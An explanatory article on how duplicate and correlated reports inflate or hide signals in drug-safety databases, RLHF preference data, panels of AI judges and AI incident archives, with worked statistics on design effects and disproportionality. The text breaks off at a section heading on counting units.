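# How Duplicate and Correlated Reports Distort the Signals AI Systems Learn From

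## What duplicate reports are and how they distort a count

A duplicate report describes an event or opinion that another record in the same collection already describes. AI systems learn from large collections of records, such as accounts of accidents, users' votes and complaints, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Most learning methods give every record the same weight, as though each one were new evidence. When several records come from one event, they can inflate the estimate of a risk, or make an estimate seem to rest on much more evidence than it does.

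In one clear case from drug safety, Tian and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse event database in 2022 for the side effects of four cancer drugs. They found 16 reports linking one of the drugs, niraparib, to lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a progressive lung disease that affects about five women in a million. The odds of this disease were 471 times as high among reports on niraparib as among all other reports.

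Staff at GSK, which makes niraparib, checked that figure in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors* (Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues, 2023). They ran the database through a duplicate-detection program, which left six reports, and obtained the details of those six through a freedom-of-information request. All six gave the same country, treatment dates, lot number and seven suspect drugs. GSK's own subsidiary had filed one, and the makers of the other drugs had filed the other five. Schilder and colleagues concluded that the true count was probably 1. Their employer has an obvious interest in that answer, and they examined six reports in detail rather than all 16, but a shared lot number and shared dates are hard to explain any other way. Tian and colleagues had removed duplicates using identification numbers, but that method misses duplicates when each company's report carries its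 own number.

### Reports, cases and clusters

From here on, a *report* is one record in a pool, whether an account of an incident, a complaint, a vote or a preference judgment. A *case* is the single event, or one person's opinion, that one or more reports describe. The niraparib patient was one case with at least six reports.

Two reports of a case that match in every respect are *exact duplicates*, which a computer finds easily. *Near-duplicates* have the same content but differ in wording or detail. When people fill in forms, most duplicates are near-duplicates. For example, three of the six niraparib reports left out the patient's age and weight. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) manually checked 2,297 FDA reports and found 237 sets of duplicates. The reports agreed on all seven items the researchers compared,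 which included age, sex, the suspect drugs and the adverse event codes, in only 39 of those sets (16%).

*Correlated reports* concern different cases or record different judgments, but they share a cause, such as one source, one rater or one prompt, so they are not independent evidence. If one rater who prefers long answers judges 500 pairs of answers, the 500 judgments are real and distinct, but that preference affects all of them. A group of reports that duplicate or correlate with one another is called a *cluster*.

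If the same faulty product injures a thousand people, their reports describe a thousand cases, not duplicates of one, and merging them would hide the scale of the harm. The reports share a cause, the fault, but they are still independent because the fault is what they are evidence about. A useful test is whether an error in one report would also appear in the others. If one injured person misremembers what happened, the other 999 accounts are unaffected, but if a thousand posts repeat one mistaken account, all thousand are mistaken. Statisticians call the injured people's reports independent *given the truth*, which is the kind of independence a count needs.

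### The right unit depends on the question

One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot's advice has led to a poisoning. A second report of that case can still help, because a family's account can be checked against the hospital's, but a tenth copy of the hospital's account adds no evidence.

It is harder to find out how often such poisonings happen. That requires counting each case once, however many reports it drew, and dividing by the number of people who asked for such advice. Collections of voluntary reports usually have no denominator, a limitation that Schilder and colleagues note for the FDA's database. Without one, there is no figure to compare with an inflated case count that would make the inflation obvious.

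A count of the people who hold a view should include each person once. Two people who send the same form letter count as two, while one person who sends two letters in different words counts as one. A program that merges similar texts would get both cases wrong, because it would drop one of the people who sent the form letter and count the person who wrote two letters twice.

In medicine, one clinical trial can produce several articles. Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, requires reviewers to group all the reports of a study so that the study is the unit of interest, as *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* explains.

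### How records become a training signal

Pooled reports reach AI systems by several routes. Analysts tally incidents to estimate which systems and uses are risky. Companies turn votes, ratings and complaints into rankings of answers or whole models. A third route shows most clearly how duplicates affect the arithmetic, because its formula is short and widely used.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for shaping how a language model answers. A developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, either a person or another AI model, marks the better one. The two answers and their label make up a *preference pair*. The developer uses many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, and then uses the scores to train the language model.

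Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the logarithms of the strengths, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

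The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training means adjusting the scores until the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to minimise, called the loss, as a sum over every record in the dataset:

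Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to one recorded choice. The terms are added because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. If the records are not independent, multiplying their probabilities this way is wrong, but the computer will still add the terms.

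If the dataset contains k copies of one record, the sum contains k identical terms, so that record pulls on the scores k times as hard. A single record pulls on the gap with a force equal to the probability that the model still assigns to the choice the rater did *not* make. A record that the model already fits at 88% therefore pulls with a force of about 0.12. Ten copies of it pull with a force of 1.2, which is more than any single record can exert, even one that the model gets completely wrong. Lambert's sample code averages the loss where Halpern and colleagues sum it, but either way the copied record counts k times as much as its neighbours.

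Errors in the scores can also grow in the next stage. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of that stage, the odds between two answers depend on the exponential of β times their score gap, where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 5, an error of 0.5 in the gap changes those odds by a factor of about 12.

### A shifted average and a false certainty

Duplication distorts a count in two ways, which a small example can show separately. In the example, 40 raters compare the same two answers, and 30 prefer A while 10 prefer B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or 1.10, which gives A a 75% chance of winning a comparison.

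Suppose that every record enters the dataset twice. The tally is now 60 to 20, and the best estimate of the gap is still 1.10. But the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone would produce, changes. Calculated in the usual way, it falls from 0.37 to 0.26, though nobody has asked any new raters. Anyone who uses it to decide whether A is better, or whether to stop collecting data, will decide too early.

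If instead only the ten records favouring B are copied, so that each appears four times, the tally becomes 30 to 40 and the reward model learns that B is the better answer. Duplicating every record equally makes the average look too certain without changing it, while uneven duplication also moves the average.

Duplication tends to be uneven across cases, because whatever makes a case worth reporting also makes it worth reporting again. Among the reports that Janiczak and colleagues checked, 97% of the duplicates described a serious outcome, compared with 83% of the other reports.

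Both kinds of damage occur in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* compares the results of two meta-analyses with and without the studies that had entered them twice. In one, the duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14. In the other, the average stayed the same, but the "fail-safe number", the number of unseen studies with no effect needed to overturn the result, rose from 14.7 to 17.5. These changes are modest and come from only two meta-analyses. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* cites an older case study of a larger distortion, in which covert duplicate publication led reviewers to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%.

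### How many independent reports a cluster is worth

Survey research has a standard measure of false certainty. When n independent reports each record a number, such as 1 for "prefers A" and 0 for "prefers B", the variance of their average is v/n, where v is the variance of a single report.

Now sort the reports into clusters of m. Let ρ be the correlation between any two reports in the same cluster, and assume no correlation between clusters. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of reports. The individual variances come to nv. Each report also has m − 1 companions in its cluster, and each companion contributes a covariance of ρv, which adds n(m − 1)ρv in all. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

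Variance = (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Medical researchers use the same factor when they assign whole clinics, rather than single patients, to a treatment. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. If clusters differ a great deal but members of the same cluster hardly differ, ρ is close to 1.

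When ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and every report counts in full. When ρ = 1, as with exact duplicates, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

Between the extremes the loss is faster than most people would guess. Take 100 reports in ten clusters of ten, with 70 of the 100 in favour of some answer:

| Correlation within clusters (ρ) | Effective sample size | Standard error of the 70% share |
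| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 0.05 | 69 | 5.5 points |
| 0.2 | 36 | 7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | 10.7 points |
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 14.5 points |

At ρ = 0.8 the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the hundred reports carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the clusters would calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79% and conclude that there was a clear majority. The corrected interval runs from about 44% to 96%, which includes 50%, an even split.

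Collecting more reports from the same ten clusters barely increases the effective sample size. As the clusters grow, it approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which here is 12.5. A million reports would raise it only from 12.2 to 12.5, less than adding an eleventh cluster would.

Even weak correlation can greatly reduce the information in a set of reports if the clusters are large. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20 in practice. At ρ = 0.05, 1,000 reports in clusters of 100 provide about as much information as 168 independent reports.

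The formula assumes clusters of equal size, which pools of reports rarely have. The same guide to educational studies suggests using the average cluster size when sizes vary little, and the largest one as a cautious choice. With duplicates, the average can greatly overstate the effective sample size. For example, a pool of 100 reports might cover ten cases, with 91 identical reports of one notorious case and one report of each of the other nine. The average cluster size is 10, which suggests an effective sample size of 10. Calculating the variances with the actual cluster sizes gives 1.2, so an average over this pool describes almost entirely the one notorious case.

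The design effect also doesn't correct a shifted average. It widens the interval around the 70%, but if one side's reports had more copies than the other's, the interval has the wrong centre, and only removing or down-weighting the copies will change that.

### Why a majority of correlated judges disappoints

A common way to handle unreliable judgments is to collect several and take the majority. The case for this goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 68% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time with nine jurors and 97% with 25.

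Keeping the jurors apart does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and training, and that these common causes make their votes correlate. For example, one misleading witness can push all of them toward the wrong verdict.

A variation on the example shows how much shared evidence can lower a jury's accuracy. Suppose the evidence is sound for 80% of questions, where each juror is right 80% of the time, and misleading for the other 20%, where each juror is right only 20% of the time. Each juror is still right 68% of the time overall. But a majority of nine is now right 79% of the time instead of 87%, and no jury of any size gets past 80%, because adding jurors averages out only the errors they make separately, and a large jury gets nearly every misleading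 question wrong. The encyclopedia entry gives a theorem for this situation. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way).

AI developers face this problem because they often use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. Kohli measured how much each pair of judges tended to err on the same questions, and the average correlation was 0.39. Treating the panel as a single cluster gives an effective sample size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes.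 Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors, allowing for some questions being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On the 319 questions where all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

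Some of the correlation could come from ambiguous questions, where the models' shared "errors" may be a defensible minority reading. But on the questions where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. The result also held when the judges picked the better of two answers, a task much closer to reward-model training. There, nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, and the best single judge beat the panel by 95.5% to 92.7%.

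Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of this panel, and their errors may overlap more or less than these did. Anyone who has a few hundred questions with known answers can easily repeat the calculation.

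### People double-count too

People who read the reports may fail to notice the overlap or allow for it. Economists call this *correlation neglect*, and they have produced it in laboratory experiments under conditions that should make it easy to avoid.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent and equally reliable signal. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Half the participants received these four numbers. The other half received the first signal, 12, and then its average with each of the other three signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

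Both groups had the same information. Someone who receives 12 and 10.5 can work out that the hidden signal was 9, since 9 and 12 average to 10.5. Simply averaging the four messages instead yields 9.88, because it gives the first computer five-eighths of the total weight when it should have a quarter. Someone who reads four newspapers that all draw on one press agency faces the same problem.

The participants still double-counted, even though they knew how the messages were generated and had to calculate such messages themselves in a set of questions before starting. The median estimate in this task was 8 in the group with independent signals and 9.1 in the group with correlated ones. The groups differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. On a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none, the median participant with correlated messages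 scored 0.68, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. The mistake cost participants in that group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned from their estimates. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

These estimates were too high when the first computer's signal was too high and too low when it was too low, so the errors cancel across many tasks. In the task above, the container held 10 items, and the naive estimate of 9.88 happened to be closer than the correctly calculated one. Results like these make the habit hard to unlearn from experience.

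Most participants either corrected for the overlap almost fully or hardly at all, and the difference seems to have depended more on whether they noticed the problem than on whether they could do the arithmetic. With only two computers and one combined message, the median score fell to 0.00. When Enke and Zimmermann drew attention to the overlap by having the same people work with both the independent and the correlated versions, the great majority gave correct estimates. A pool of thousands of reports, with no labels to show which ones share a source, has neither the simplicity of the first setup nor the prompt of the second.

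The same mistake can occur when a person checks an AI model's output against their own knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's signal and their own as independent given the truth. This assumption does no harm unless the two signals draw on overlapping information, in which case the person counts the overlap twice and mistakes agreement for confirmation.

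People can also give related sources too little credit. In the experiments reported in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019), participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. Giving reviewers an estimate of the correlation, ρ, would therefore work better than telling them to be suspicious of anything that looks related, which could make some of their judgments worse.

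## Drug-safety databases: how duplicates create and hide warnings

Drug-safety databases hold millions of reports, but few carry a label showing which others describe the same patient. Regulators keep these databases because clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects. Once a medicine is on sale, patients, health workers and drug companies can report any harm it may have caused. The FDA's database, FAERS, held over 29 million reports by 2024, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025). *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) puts VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, at 44 million reports from 160 countries.

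### How one patient becomes several reports

Often two people report the same reaction. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) gives the examples of a patient and a health professional, and of several professionals who treat the same patient. One person can also produce two reports by telling both the drug's maker and the regulator, because the maker then sends in its own version. European rules treat that version as a valid report even when the company knows that the patient may already have contacted the authorities.

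Cases published in medical journals can produce many more duplicates. Drug companies search the journals for patients their products may have harmed, and report what they find. If a patient took a generic medicine, every company that sells it may file the same case. If the patient took seven suspect drugs, as the niraparib patient did, the makers of all seven may file it. Han, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of literature-derived duplicate records in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System*, trace many of the duplicates in FAERS to such filings. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* mentions published cases that appear in FAERS between two and ten times, each time under a different case number.

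Follow-up reports can also create duplicates. When a doctor later sends in a patient's test results or final outcome, that information belongs in the original report. If someone enters it under a new case number instead, the same patient appears in the database twice.

Companies and regulators also copy cases from one another's databases. In 2018 the European Medicines Agency launched a pilot that requires certain companies to monitor the European database for cases involving their own medicines. A company may find a case there that a competitor filed, and may then have to send it to the FDA, which may already have it from the competitor. Janiczak and colleagues think this kind of copying helps explain why 42% of the duplicate reports they examined drew on another regulator's records, compared with 11% of the other reports.

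*Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (2022) reports that, over three years, seven drug companies sent 2.5 million versions of case reports to regulators 7.6 million times, an average of 3.0 times per version. For serious cases, published cases and reactions missing from the drug's label, the averages ranged from 3.5 to 6.1, and about 12% of versions went to ten or more authorities. At the median company, 30% of the authorities that received the sixth version of a case had missed at least one earlier version, so regulators can hold different accounts of the same patient.

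The average of 3.0 is not a rate of duplication. In *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024) distinguish replication, which puts copies of a report in several places, from duplication, which puts unlinked copies in the same place. If ten regulators each hold one copy of a case, none of their databases contains a duplicate of it, but forwarding a copy or pooling the files can create one. Kiguba and colleagues list database mergers among the causes of duplication. The FDA is now merging FAERS and six other older databases into AEMS, a platform it launched in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' commercial guide *FAERS 2026* (2026).

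### How analysts turn counts into alarms

Nobody can read 29 million reports, so analysts screen them by computer for pairs of a drug and an adverse event that deserve a closer look. They call such a pair a *signal*. Without a count of the people who took each drug, they cannot calculate a risk, so they use *disproportionality*: they check whether a drug and an event appear together more often than the rest of the database would predict. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists several measures of it. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

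PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) / (share of all other reports that mention the event)

A PRR of 2 means that the event makes up twice as large a share of the drug's reports as of reports for all other drugs. A common rule flags a drug-event pair that has at least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared (χ²) of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the report counts are from the counts expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more about one time in 20. *Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to anti-osteoporosis drugs* applies this rule alongside other measures. The cut-offs are conventions, and *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model* calls thresholds of this type ad hoc.

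Suppose a drug has 200 reports, two of which mention liver failure. Among the 200,000 reports on other drugs, 1,000 mention it. The shares are 1% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 2.0, but two reports are too few for an alarm. Now suppose that each of the two cases reaches the database three times. The drug has 204 reports, six of them on liver failure:

| | Liver-failure reports on the drug | PRR | χ² | Alarm |
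| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cases, one report each | 2 of 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Same two cases, three reports each | 6 of 204 | 5.9 | 24.3 | Yes |

The four extra reports carry no new information, but the pair now passes all three tests by a wide margin. The European Medicines Agency's guideline likewise notes that one or two duplicates matter a great deal when three reports can be enough to flag an association.

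Duplicates can also hide a signal, because the PRR is a ratio and they can enter its lower half. Take a drug with 600 reports, six of which mention liver failure, and a background of 200,000 reports with 900 mentions. This pair only just triggers the rule. It then disappears if each liver-failure report on *other* drugs arrives three times, or if 300 of the drug's reports on some well-known side effect do:

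| | Liver-failure reports on the drug | Liver-failure reports on other drugs | PRR | χ² | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duplicates | 6 of 600 | 900 of 200,000 | 2.2 | 4.02 | Yes |
| Background liver-failure reports tripled | 6 of 600 | 2,700 of 201,800 | 0.75 | 0.5 | No |
| 300 of the drug's other reports tripled | 6 of 1,200 | 900 of 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 | No |

Tripling is a drastic assumption, but just over 100 surplus liver-failure reports on other drugs, or about 11%, would be enough to bring the PRR below 2. The alarm could disappear even without duplicates, because some analysts apply a correction to chi-squared for small counts, which would lower it from 4.02 to 2.9.

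A general formula covers all these examples. It is exact for the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR that compares odds instead of shares and the measure behind the niraparib figure of 471. Let k₁ be the average number of reports per case for the drug with the event, k₂ for the drug with other events, k₃ for other drugs with the event, and k₄ for everything else. Then:

Odds ratio in the database = odds ratio among cases × (k₁ × k₄) / (k₂ × k₃)

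If all four averages are equal, they cancel and the ratio is correct, however many duplicates there are. The ratio is wrong only when some kinds of case have more copies than others. Uniform duplication can still raise an alarm, though, because it increases chi-squared and the number of reports counted toward the minimum. If every report in the first example's database appeared four times, the PRR would still be 2.0, but there would be eight reports and a chi-squared of 4.01.

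### How many duplicates the databases hold

Estimates of how many reports are duplicates vary so widely that an average is of little use. The review by Kiguba and colleagues covers 58 papers and guidelines on duplication, only five of which address how common it is. In VigiBase, a matching program flagged 2.5% of the reports that arrived between 2000 and 2010 as suspected duplicates. The rate was 0.7% for Spain, 0.8% for Japan, 9.2% for Korea and 15% for both Austria and the Czech Republic. It was above the overall rate for deaths (5%) and published cases (11%). These figures leave out about half the reports, which had too little detail for the program to compare, and the program misses many duplicates among the rest. For FAERS, the review cites an estimate of 5% to 20% for the period up to 2000.

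According to the formula, uneven duplication rates like these can distort the signal. Drugs whose cases often appear in journals, and side effects that are fatal, tend to have more copies per case than their comparison groups.

Janiczak and colleagues, who work at the FDA, could read the full accounts that the public version of FAERS leaves out. Their 2,297 reports came from 12 safety reviews of different drugs and side effects that the agency completed in 2020. Two reviewers judged each report, and a third person settled disagreements. They classified 901 reports (39%) as duplicates, in 237 sets. The median set had two reports and the largest had 21. The other 1,396 reports each described a separate case, so the sample covered 1,633 cases. Counting every report as a case would have overstated the number of cases by 41%.

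The share of duplicates ranged from none of the 101 reports in a review of a urology drug to 51 of 54 (94%) in a review of heart problems with an anti-infective. The three reviews with the highest shares involved drugs sold as 33 to 50 products, which is consistent with many manufacturers filing the same case. But the number of products cannot be the whole explanation, because a rheumatology drug with only one product had 31% duplicates, about twice the share in a diabetes review covering 13 products.

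The researchers chose this convenience sample of reviews for variety rather than at random, and each review had begun because somebody had already noticed a possible signal. They expect such reviews to contain more duplicates than FAERS as a whole. An earlier study they cite found a lower but still substantial level across FDA reviews. In half of those reviews, reviewers noted that at least 10% of the reports were duplicates, and in about a quarter they put the share above 25%.

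Janiczak and colleagues also did not measure how the duplicates affected signals, and their other results make the effect hard to guess. Reports in the same set seldom agreed in full, and the adverse event codes matched in only 29% of sets. Three reports of one patient may therefore add one report to each of three different events, in which case each count grows by less than in the worked example but more counts are inflated. The suspect drugs matched in 70% of sets, so copies were spread across different drugs less often.

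Hauben, Reich and colleagues (2007), in *'Extreme Duplication' in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database*, used the term extreme duplication for when most of the reports on a drug and an event are duplicates. Published cases are a common cause. Hung, Hauben and colleagues (2022), in *More extreme duplication in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System*, looked for reports that cite the same journal article in different formats. In the extreme examples they found, between 66% and 87% of the reports were duplicates, and many of these examples concerned drug abuse. That range applies only to the extreme examples, where the share is above half by definition, but Kiguba and colleagues quote it as though it described published cases in FAERS generally.

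### Few studies compare signals before and after cleaning

The arithmetic shows that duplicates can create and hide signals. How often they do so in a real database is largely unknown, because very few studies have compared a database's signals with and without them. Kiguba and colleagues list 14 papers on the consequences of duplication, but their only specific example of an exaggerated signal is quinine and thrombocytopenia, a dangerous shortage of blood platelets. In FAERS, 28 of the 141 reports of that reaction to quinine up to 2000 were duplicates.

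Removing those 28 leaves 113 cases, which would lower the PRR by about a fifth. The signal would remain without the duplicates, and doctors have long known that quinine can cause thrombocytopenia.

Niraparib is the opposite extreme. If the 16 reports of lung disease were really one, its odds ratio falls from 471 to roughly 29, which is still very high because the disease is so rare in the database that even one report stands out. The minimum of three reports is meant to stop a single odd case from raising an alarm, but duplicates allowed one case to meet it. For such small counts, Schilder and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which pull extreme ratios back toward 1 when few reports support them. This helps with a single report, but a method that counts 16 copies as 16 patients will pull the ratio back far less than it should.

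Hauben and colleagues came across their example during a demonstration of commercial signal-detection software. The software flagged a strong association that turned out to consist mostly of duplicates, even though it had procedures for detecting them. This is a documented false alarm, but a chance discovery cannot show how common such alarms are.

Researchers who analyse FAERS usually remove some duplicates. For example, *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started from 21.6 million records and removed 3.4 million (16%) by keeping only the latest record for each case number. This removes old versions of the same report but, as with niraparib, leaves copies with different case numbers. Researchers can therefore truthfully report removing millions of duplicates when their data still contain those most likely to mislead.

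Janiczak and colleagues think that removing duplicates with an imperfect method is probably better than leaving them in. That seems right for false alarms, but it is their judgment, not a finding of their study. Barrett and colleagues also warn that inflated counts can distract reviewers from more important cases, but they test how well their program finds duplicates, not how the signals change.

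The best real example of a hidden signal involves genuine reports rather than copies. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) used VigiBase to examine venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. In the full database, the signal appeared only in 2010, by which time there were 81 reports where the rest of the database predicted 23. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it. Removing the rhabdomyolysis reports that involved statins made the venlafaxine signal appear seven years earlier, in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected. The statin reports had the same effect as the tripled background reports in the second table, because the formula gives the same result whether 900 extra reports are surplus copies or come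 from new patients who took another drug.

### Publicity, lawsuits and company policy

The venlafaxine analysis and the others by Fusaroli and colleagues show what can still go wrong in a database after it has been cleaned. They excluded suspected duplicates at the start, so they cannot show what deduplication achieves. They also dropped reports that came from a country other than the one where the event took place. Disproportionality analysis assumes that different reports describe different events and that people produced those reports independently, and removing duplicates helps only with the first assumption.

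Publicity can break the assumption that reports are independent. Up to 1998, VigiBase contained one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, too few to count as a signal. For 1999 there were 42, compared with 0.4 expected from the rest of the database. By then, a fraudulent study, since retracted, had claimed that the vaccine caused autism, and the press had covered the claim heavily. The new reports could each describe a different child with a genuine diagnosis, so a search for duplicates would not have removed them. But they shared the same false reason for suspecting the vaccine. Reports of autism with other vaccines rose too.

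Lawsuits can have a similar effect. VigiBase holds 886 reports that link docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, to anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, when 101 would be expected from the rest of the database. Most of the reports arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them list the same seven problems: anhedonia, hair loss, anxiety, discomfort, emotional distress, injury and pain. That combination occurs only six other times in VigiBase. Fusaroli and colleagues infer that the reports probably came from a single court case. The signal disappeared after they removed every report with all seven problems, which left 67 reports of anhedonia against 97 expected.

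The plaintiffs may well have been hundreds of different patients with real injuries. Hair loss is a recognised effect of docetaxel, and a lawsuit can reveal cases that would otherwise go unreported. But if one legal document supplied the list of symptoms, its mention of anhedonia is closer to one piece of evidence than to 800. The same reports may therefore be strong evidence about hair loss but weak evidence about anhedonia.

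Comparing countries can help expose this kind of cluster. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* notes that FAERS accepts reports from lawyers and includes reports produced by litigation, while lawyers account for only 0.3% of reports in Canada's database and 0.02% in Japan's. A signal that appears only in FAERS is therefore more suspect, though the reason may also be that doctors elsewhere rarely prescribe the drug. Agreement between countries is not conclusive either, because similar reporting habits can produce the same false signal in each.

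Company policy can generate correlated reports without any publicity. Many drug companies run support programmes that keep in regular contact with patients, so they hear about deaths and hospital stays that nobody blames on the drug. If a company cannot rule out a connection, it has to report the event. Klein, Scholl and colleagues (2018) call these precautionary reports in *When More Is Less*. They used a text-mining program to find such reports in the Dutch national database, and compared the signals for three drugs before and after removing them. The program classified 89% of the reports on an erythropoietin (for anaemia) as precautionary, along with 79% of those on a bisphosphonate (for strengthening bone) and 59% of those on an endothelin receptor antagonist (for high blood pressure in the lungs).

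| Drug | Signals before | Signals lost | Signals gained | Signals after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erythropoietin | 54 | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Bisphosphonate | 175 | 101 | 8 | 82 |
| Endothelin receptor antagonist | 64 | 26 | 5 | 43 |

Just over half of the original 293 signals disappeared, among them "euthanasia" and "hospice care", which reflect how ill the patients were. The 29 new signals had been hidden because so many reports of death and hospital stays made every other event look rare by comparison. Klein and colleagues judged that 21 of the 29 deserved further investigation, since neither the patients' illness nor the drug's intended use obviously explained them.

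This before-and-after comparison is fuller than any in the studies of duplicates, and it confirms that one block of reports can create false signals and hide others at the same time. The size of the effect may differ for other drugs, because Klein and colleagues chose these three for their many reports of death, and the program removed far more reports than deduplication normally would. Some of the lost signals may also have been real. One was lung infection with the erythropoietin, which the researchers attributed to patients' other illnesses because the reports gave no reason to suspect the drug.

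## AI incident databases: many news stories about one event

The main public databases of harm from AI collect mostly news stories, whereas drug-safety databases collect forms about individual patients. One accident can produce dozens of stories, so the AI databases need a way to identify which ones describe the same event. Human editors do this at the AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive that opened to the public in 2020, while software does it at the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

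### Reports, incidents and variants

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out AIID's current rules. An *incident report* is one source document, such as an article, a court filing or a recall notice. An *incident* is a short record, written by the editors, of a specific event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. The editors can attach any number of reports to one incident, just as several drug-safety forms can describe one patient.

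When a new article arrives, an editor searches the existing incidents by company, system, place, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. If the database already has the event, the editor attaches the article to that incident. A new event gets a new incident number. An article about a general risk rather than a specific event becomes an "issue". If the match is unclear, the editor keeps the report and asks for a review.

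Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, built a search tool that suggests the incidents whose reports most resemble a new text. In testing, it matched about 94% of reports to the right incident. They noted that incidents with few reports might get lower similarity scores. If so, editors are more likely to create a second record for an obscure event than for a famous one.

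*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the *variant* to handle the huge numbers of similar failures that AIID's editors expected generative AI to produce. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam also wanted to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for safety testing.

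A variant is therefore a new case, not a duplicate. Editors can give a variant its own incident number when merging it with the known incident would hide something important, such as a different victim or place. The number of incidents therefore depends on editors' judgment.

### How the count depends on the unit

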